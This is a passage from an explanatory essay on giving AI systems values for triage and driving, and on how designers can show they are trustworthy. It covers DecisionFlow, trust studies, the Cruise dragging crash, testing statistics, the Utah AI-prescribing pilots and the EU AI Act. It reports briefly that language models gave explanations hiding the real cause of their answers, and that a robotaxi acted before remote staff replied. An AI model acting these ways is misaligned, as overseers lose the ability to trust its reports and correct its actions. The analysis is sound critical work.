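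### From a profile to a decision

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, explain in detail how a language model can turn a target attribute into a choice. The input is a description of the case, the possible actions and the target, such as high fairness. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model lists the facts that might matter, such as the severity of each injury, and fills in a table of how they apply to each action.
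2. It gives each fact a weight that suits the target, and drops those with low weights.
3. It converts the table into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up a score for each action.
4. It chooses the action with the highest score and writes an explanation.

Suppose a thief and the woman who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the medic can treat only one at a time. *ALIGN* (2025), a tool for comparing automated decision-makers, includes a similar case in which a model set to favour moral desert chooses a different patient than it does without that setting. The scores in this version are invented.

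| | Thief | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lack of blame | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score if only urgency counts (high fairness) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Score if both count equally (high moral desert) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The fair profile puts the thief first, and the moral-desert profile puts the woman first. If the weights add up to 1, the choice switches to the woman when blame gets more than about 27% of the weight. DecisionFlow's triage tests used a cutoff of 0.3, so the second step would drop a blame weight of 0.28. The woman would come first before that step and the thief after it, so a cutoff that looks like routine tidying can change who gets treated first.

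Chen and colleagues tested the method on 200 triage cases. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the method's choices matched the target 90.5% of the time for high targets but only 68% for low ones. When the researchers simply asked the model for an answer that fitted the target, the figures were 88% and 22%. With no target, GPT-4o chose the "high" option in 85.5% of cases, so it evidently had a strong bias towards that option that instructions didn't easily override.

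Some of the errors were basic. In one case, the model gave two options scores of 1.26 and 1.17 and then chose the second. In another, it was supposed to favour continuing care but failed to record that one patient was already prepared for surgery.

Kitware, a company that builds systems for In the Moment, uses a simpler final step. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains that a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the system then uses ordinary arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes this method, which gives the model a few worked examples and can aim for several attributes at once. Using arithmetic for the last step should at least prevent a model from choosing the lower score.

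Newer models follow stated priorities better, though unevenly. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested models on 1,248 variants of emergency triage cases. GPT-5.4 closely followed instructions about how to balance safety against scarce resources. Claude models changed their decisions in the right direction but generally not far enough, and some smaller or non-reasoning models barely changed theirs. Clinicians also couldn't easily predict a model's default priorities, so a hospital that doesn't tell a model which priorities to follow may not know which ones it will apply.

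All these methods assume that the medical facts are correct, but on a battlefield those facts may be wrong. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) combined drone video with body sensors to recognise casualties' actions, such as limping or collapsing, and did so correctly 85.7% of the time. The casualties were healthy cadets acting out injuries, and the researchers used software to make some of their vital signs look like those of sick patients. If a system mistook the thief's light injury for a severe one, it would treat the wrong person first, even with the fairest profile.

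### Does a match in values raise trust?

Shreyas Bhat and colleagues ran some of the first direct tests of whether people trust a machine more when it shares their priorities. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) had 54 students play a soldier searching 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, software recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but a soldier who met a gunman without it lost health.

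The students used three versions of the software. One assumed that the students shared its priorities, one learned their priorities but kept pursuing its own, and one learned their priorities and adopted them. In the first experiment, the software began with a good estimate of what such students generally wanted, and the students trusted the three versions about equally. In the second, it had no such estimate, and trust averaged 0.65 out of 1 for the version that adopted the student's priorities, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for the others. The team's measured performance didn't differ significantly between versions.

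Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, used simulations to find out when a mismatch between a person's values and a robot's affects trust. In their model, an injury and a delay each carry a penalty of 10 points before weighting. A person who gives health a weight of 0.8 and time 0.2 wants the armoured robot whenever the chance of a gunman is above 25%. Software that gives health only 0.4 never recommends it, because even when injury is certain, the penalty is 4 points, compared with 6 for the delay from using the robot. The person and the software therefore agree when the risk is 10%, but at 70% they disagree and trust falls.

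Shared priorities didn't always increase trust. When the simulated person and the software were both extremely cautious, trust was low because the person judged each recommendation by its outcome. If a house turned out to be empty, sending in the armoured robot looked like a waste of time, even though it had been a sensible precaution. The simulated people followed a formula in which trust rises when advice turns out well, so this is a prediction about real people rather than evidence about them.

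Cohn and colleagues tested 32 medics, nurses and other clinicians for In the Moment and found that alignment scores didn't significantly predict trust. For the next study, they simplified the scenarios, added injury-severity scores and showed participants the options that the AI had rejected. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the priority given to saving the most lives, but not for the priority given to patients' later quality of life. When the researchers rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. They developed that method because the first scoring had worked poorly, so the rescored result needs confirmation with new participants.

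*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. Its 64 participants were mostly combat medics, and the attributes included favouring one's own unit and favouring patients who weren't to blame. Alignment significantly predicted trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so it accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The results for delegation look much better. Participants preferred an aligned system to an unaligned one in 85% of choices, the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase.

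They had to choose one of the two systems, though, so the 85% doesn't show how often a medic would hand over a decision rather than make it themselves. Participants in Cohn and colleagues' studies also didn't know whether the decision-maker was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes British trials in October 2025 in which participants learned about the AI only afterwards. Hiding the AI makes it easier to isolate the effect of shared values. But people are often less willing to accept a moral decision from a machine, so medics who knew they were dealing with AI might delegate less.

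The effect may also be little more than trust in whoever agrees with us. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage cases to 263 civilians without medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI made the same choice as the participant. Explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI. A medic with bad priorities would presumably place too much trust in a system that copied them.

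People don't always need a machine to share their values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense despite a significant mismatch in values, if the machine is more accurate or has better options. A medic might reasonably use software that is slightly too cautious if it detects internal bleeding far better than the medic can. But trusting a machine with whatever decision might arise would require an almost perfect match.

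### Whose values should count?

In Bhat and Shi's game, it made sense to follow the participant's priorities because the participant's own soldier was the one who got hurt. In triage, the medic uses the system, but the patients bear most of the risk.

Some of the attributes McVay and colleagues measured, such as how much danger to accept while treating someone, are partly for the medic to decide. A preference for one's own unit is much harder to defend. A medic who favours comrades might trust a system that does the same, but a wounded civilian would have good reason to fear it. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so a system that put a comrade with lighter injuries first would also break the law.

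The DecisionFlow tests show how a technical success can be morally worrying. The tests define low fairness as favouring people with high social status, among others, so GPT-4o's improvement from 22% to 68% on low targets may partly mean that it became better at putting high-status people first on request.

If an army ran one medic's profile in every field hospital, that medic's quirks would affect every patient in the same way, whereas the quirks of many human medics partly cancel out. A supporter of copying medics could reply that patients already depend on a medic's personal priorities, so they would be no worse off. That is reasonable if the system only ever stands in for the medic it copies.

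The user's values therefore seem a poor basis for choosing between other people. McVay and colleagues mention that their approach could be used for decision support that takes patients' own priorities into account. That would suit decisions that affect only one patient. When patients compete for the same care, a publicly accountable body could set the rule, as in a hospital, and the medic's personal style could guide the choices the rule leaves open.

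### A different standard for machines

Designers who copy people also assume that a machine should do what a good person would do in its place. Chen and Xie tested this assumption with 1,002 adults in the United States. In their story, a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Participants judged a human repairman, a robot, a robot described as programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers themselves.

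| Who is judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert, or program the robot to |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly. Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to accept sacrificing one miner, even though every robot has a programmer. Chen and Xie suggest that people may hold programmers to a stricter standard because programmers can plan ahead without the pressure of an emergency. Some of the differences were only borderline significant, and a majority in every group favoured diverting the train, so the study doesn't show that the public wants machines to do the opposite of what people do.

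Other research suggests that the standard depends on the kind of decision. Chen and Xie cite a study in which people were more willing to let a robot than a human use one victim as a means of saving others. In another study, about sharing scarce resources, people were more likely to want fairness put ahead of the greatest total benefit when the decision-maker was an AI than when it was a human. The second finding is awkward for In the Moment, because a system might perfectly copy a respected medic's decision to save the most lives and still disappoint a public that would have accepted the same decision from the medic.

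Popular expectations don't settle what the machine ought to do, but a stricter standard for the machine makes some sense, because a designer's choice may affect thousands of people rather than just the patients a medic has at hand.

### Following values without understanding them

A common objection to all four methods is that a machine can follow a value without understanding it. A program can give the thief a high score for urgency without grasping what it means to bleed to death. This matters to philosophers who ask whether a machine can deserve trust in the full sense, but an injured patient may reasonably reply that it makes no difference as long as the machine treats the right person.

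The reply works well for situations that resemble the tests. Understanding matters more in new situations, because people who know the reason for a rule can tell when it applies to a case its wording doesn't cover. Suppose someone is clinging to the outside of Dargasz's bridge. The robot might recognise no duty, because this person is neither on the bridge nor in the water, but almost any human courier would stop to help.

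Dargasz can answer that explicit reasons apply in every situation with the same morally relevant facts, and that a moral judge can add a missing reason. This is an advantage over copying a medic's habits, since people can find and fix the gap. But under Dargasz's scheme the judge corrects the robot after it has acted, which would be too late for the person clinging to the bridge.

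## What else must designers do, and how can they show that it works?

No matter how designers give a machine its values, it will meet cases they didn't think of, like the person clinging to the bridge. They can still publish its priorities, give reasons that people can check, make it hand over cases it can't handle, and let people contest its decisions. They can also report its failures quickly. Any company can claim to do these things, so each one needs a test that a company could fail.

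### Publish the value choices

People can't object to a choice they don't know about, and the pneumonia patient had never heard of the hospital's 5% threshold. Publishing such choices lets people challenge them but doesn't guarantee better ones. The liver score's five-year limit stayed in place even after a patient group objected.

A hospital should publish its threshold, who chose it and how other thresholds would affect patients, because a figure of 5% alone would mean little to most of them. It might explain that a 3% threshold would keep 200 more people in hospital each year, about eight of whom would otherwise become dangerously ill at home.

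To check that the description is complete, the hospital could give it to outsiders and ask them to predict what the program will recommend for some invented patients. If they often get it wrong, the hospital has left something out. This test could have exposed the cutoff that made the triage software ignore blame when its weight was below 0.3.

If designers published every detail, an enemy could learn exactly when a drone would abort and exploit that rule. Companies also want to protect their designs. These are reasons to show some details only to an independent inspector, but not to hide them from everyone.

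### Give reasons that predict new cases

Suppose a robotaxi slows for a ball and displays the message "A child may be nearby". If that is why it slowed, it should also slow for a scooter lying on the kerb, which engineers can check on a test track.

In a larger test, one group of people would see the machine's past decisions with its explanations, and another group would see the decisions alone. Both groups would then predict what the machine will do in 100 new cases. If the first group gets 80 right and the second 60, the explanations contain useful information about the machine. If both get 60, the explanations did not help people predict what it will do.

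A model's explanation can sound sensible and still be false. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models' explanations may be more accurate, but a hospital would have to test its own model to know.

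### Hand over in time

A machine that can't handle a case does less harm if it recognises this and asks for help. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately, it moved off again to get out of the traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

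Cruise (2024) later published an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. The car's sensors had largely lost track of the woman, so its software wrongly registered a side impact. The car's rules allowed it to pull over after a side impact, whereas it would have stayed where it was after a frontal one. An error in its map also kept it from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane. Exponent doubted that a human driver could have avoided hitting her, but thought that an attentive one would have stopped to find out what had happened.

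In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) is less forgiving about the first impact, because the car had sped up while the woman was in the crosswalk ahead of it. Koopman also notes that the car sent remote staff a request for guidance but acted before they replied.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that pulling over was supposed to make things safer. A stationary car can cause another crash, and the city's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis getting in their way. But clearing the lane after a crash means accepting some risk to anyone who may be under the car. That is a value choice, and the published analysis, parts of which Cruise blacked out, barely explains it.

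Engineers can test handovers by mixing unfamiliar cases with ordinary ones. They can measure how many errors the machine avoids by handing over, how many handovers were unnecessary and how much time the person had to act. Suppose a program would get 100 of 10,000 cases wrong. If it hands over 500 cases, including 80 of those 100, it makes 20 errors in the 9,500 it keeps. Its error rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%, but 420 of the handovers are unnecessary.

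The other 20 errors are the most worrying, because the software gives no sign that anything is wrong. Simple rules that don't depend on the software's diagnosis can prevent some of them. For example, a car that has lost track of a pedestrian and then hits something could stay still until a person has checked, no matter where its software locates the impact.

### Let people contest the decision

Sarah Meredith had no way to appeal against her liver score. An appeal can correct wrong facts about a patient or challenge a bad rule. A system that only corrected facts would not have helped her much, because her age was right and her score was presumably calculated correctly. Whoever hears appeals therefore needs the power to make exceptions and to send a rule back to the people who wrote it.

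An article in The Conversation argues that recourse, such as compensation, lets people trust an imperfect system. It calls this an educated guess because nobody had yet done the experiments. A hospital can still test whether its own appeals process works. Zero appeals could mean that patients are satisfied or that nobody told them they could appeal. The hospital would learn more by submitting appeals for invented patients whose records contain known mistakes, then measuring how many of the mistakes it corrects and how quickly.

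Some decisions leave no time to appeal. Parents can still challenge the speed a robotaxi company has chosen for the street outside their children's school, but civilians can't challenge the rules an enemy has set for its drones.

### Disclose failures promptly

At 3:45 on the morning after the San Francisco crash, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met state and federal regulators later that day. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". A poor internet connection probably kept the regulators from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise told them it had happened. City police and fire officials, who saw the video clearly, asked about the dragging. Reporters saw only a clip that ended before the dragging.

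Cruise also omitted the dragging from the written reports it sent to NHTSA after one day and after ten days, although it had given the agency the full video. Its account of the cause of the crash was largely true. Early news stories had wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision, and executives concentrated on correcting them. But an accurate account of the Nissan's role can still mislead a regulator if it omits the dragging.

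California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. Koopman suggests the department was arguably reacting more to feeling duped than to the crash. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the car still. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and required Cruise to report regularly on its traffic violations and major software updates.

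Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone is less clear. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but didn't find that employees had intended to deceive them. Later in 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes accept such agreements to avoid a trial, but the admission is still better evidence about Cruise's intent than the findings of a law firm it hired.

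In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that GM cited the cost and growing competition. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion by then, so the crash was probably only part of the reason.

An inspector could test a company's disclosure by choosing incidents at random from its internal records and checking what it told the regulator and when. At Cruise, an engineer described the dragging within about six hours of the crash, but the state regulator didn't receive the full video until ten days later.

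### How much can testing show?

Suppose a machine fails in a fraction *p* of cases of some kind, and the cases are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*. Showing that a machine fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and one failure raises that number to about 4,700.

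| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The cases used to show that a system works must include the kind of situation in question. According to Cruise, the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Five million miles without one would suggest a rate below about 0.6 per million miles, but in those miles no car had to respond to an injured person underneath it.

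The cases also have to be independent. Driving past the same school bus 3,000 times on a sunny street shows very little about buses in the rain. And if an update changes how the car treats buses, the testers may have to start counting again.

### Staged release in Utah

Designers can let a machine take on real cases before everything is settled, and reduce the checking as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and other skin products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after the AI has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample.

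If the physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they found none in the first 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of reaching the weekly samples without seriously harming anyone. This risk may be tolerable for acne creams, because most mistakes will cause nothing worse than a rash, but it would be alarming for heart drugs.

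The evidence is much weaker for unusual patients. Doctors generally avoid prescribing some acne creams during pregnancy. If 2% of patients are pregnant, the first 500 will include about ten of them. If the AI makes no mistakes with those ten, the company can conclude only that it probably makes mistakes with fewer than about one in four pregnant patients. The company could fix this by testing the AI on many invented pregnant patients and having physicians review every real one, even after the 500th patient.

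Physicians' approval also measures whether they agree with the AI, not whether patients get better. Deseret News (2026) reports that Doctronic, a company in an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions, says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. If physicians would renew 99% of prescriptions, a program that renewed every one would also match them 99% of the time, but it would miss every patient who should stop taking the drug. A physician who gets used to approving prescriptions may also miss the AI's mistakes.

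Random samples are better at revealing patterns than at protecting individuals. In the renewal pilot described in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and later about 10% at random. If the AI makes ten dangerous mistakes in 10,000 renewals, a 10% sample will catch one on average and has a 35% chance of catching none. By the time a physician reviews a renewal, the patient may already have taken the drug. Still, counting each class of drug separately makes sense, because a clean record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence about antidepressants.

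Setting a number of patients determines how much evidence the state will collect, but not which results should stop the pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that the AI would have to show consistent safety before the next stage, and that reviewers scored disagreements between the AI and physicians for risk.

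The reply is persuasive about the first stage, but the board was worried about later stages. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) similarly objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A staged release is meant to reduce review, so the objection is strongest if the state moves to the next stage without publishing the evidence for doing so.

Utah's pilots include other protections. In the renewal pilot, patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician's review, and the AI must hand off cases with conflicting information. In the acne pilot, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

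### Filling the gap

Simulation can supply 3,000 rare cases overnight, but only cases that somebody has thought of. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the San Francisco crash scenario an "insane hypothetical" even while they were analysing the crash. He thinks it was quite foreseeable that a car might throw a pedestrian into another lane. Simulated people may also behave differently from real ones. Engineers can check for this by simulating situations that cars have met on the road and comparing the results with what happened, but they can't check situations that nobody has recorded.

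In *adversarial testing*, people deliberately look for ways to make a machine fail. In a day, they can find faults that might never appear in a million miles of ordinary driving. But because they choose their cases, the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, and if they find nothing, they may only have searched poorly. Using two teams makes it possible to estimate how many faults remain. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15 and ten are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. If both teams tend to overlook the same kinds of fault, however, the true number will be higher.

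An *assurance case* combines different kinds of evidence. Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021) defines it as a collection of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. The main claim might be that a robotaxi won't move while someone may be underneath it. In Cruise's design, this depended on the car detecting an impact and locating it correctly. A reviewer who saw the argument written out could have asked what would happen if the car got the location wrong.

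Tate also wants evidence that people will use the system correctly. Older software for reading breast scans helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinics it raised costs without improving detection. Newer programs have done much better in a large Swedish trial, and an assurance case for a hospital needs this kind of evidence.

People who write assurance cases usually want the system approved, so they may look mainly for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers, largely because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of successful flying. A company could reduce this risk by paying independent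 reviewers to argue that the system is unsafe.

### Why designers can't build trust

A system could pass all these tests and still fail to win people's trust. Everett and colleagues argue that engineers can program a system to be safe but can't program trust, because people form their own impressions. Tate gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, which airlines stopped flying after two fatal crashes. When American Airlines brought it back, the company publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This may well have reassured passengers, even though it wasn't evidence a regulator could use.

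RUSI considers trust in the surrounding organisation the hardest part of trusting military AI, and arguably the most critical. Cruise's experience supports this, since the company could fix its software much faster than it could repair its relationship with regulators.

Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether explanations increase trust, as many designers hope they will. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. By Tate's more sensible standard, an explanation is useful if it helps people rely on the system when they should, or gives a regulator better grounds for believing a specific claim about it.

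### Standards and the EU AI Act

Several technical standards cover parts of these demands, but most are voluntary and concern how designers work rather than which values they choose. The EU's AI Act is binding and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems.

| Demand | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Relevant standard |
|---|---|---|
| Publish value choices | Developers must record key design choices and what the system optimises, but for the authorities rather than the public | IEEE 7000 sets out a process for turning people's values into design requirements |
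| Give reasons | People can ask for the main elements of a significant decision in certain listed uses | IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for users, investigators and others |
| Hand over in time | A person must be able to override or stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias | ISO 21448 makes carmakers look for dangerous situations in which nothing has broken |
| Allow contests | People can complain to an authority, and EU data protection law separately lets them contest many fully automated decisions | IEEE 7001 can help by making the decision easier to examine |
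| Disclose failures | Developers must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or ten if someone has died | UL 4600 requires an assurance case that developers keep up to date with experience on the road |

Developers don't yet have to meet the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as ranking emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

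Even then, the Act will do more for patients than for pedestrians or civilians. It might eventually give a hospital patient the right to learn why software ranked her below someone else. The Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle rules, which the EU must bring into line with the Act's requirements as it updates them. It doesn't apply to weapons that armies use only for military purposes, so a farmer whose truck a drone mistook for a rocket launcher would have no right under the Act to learn why.
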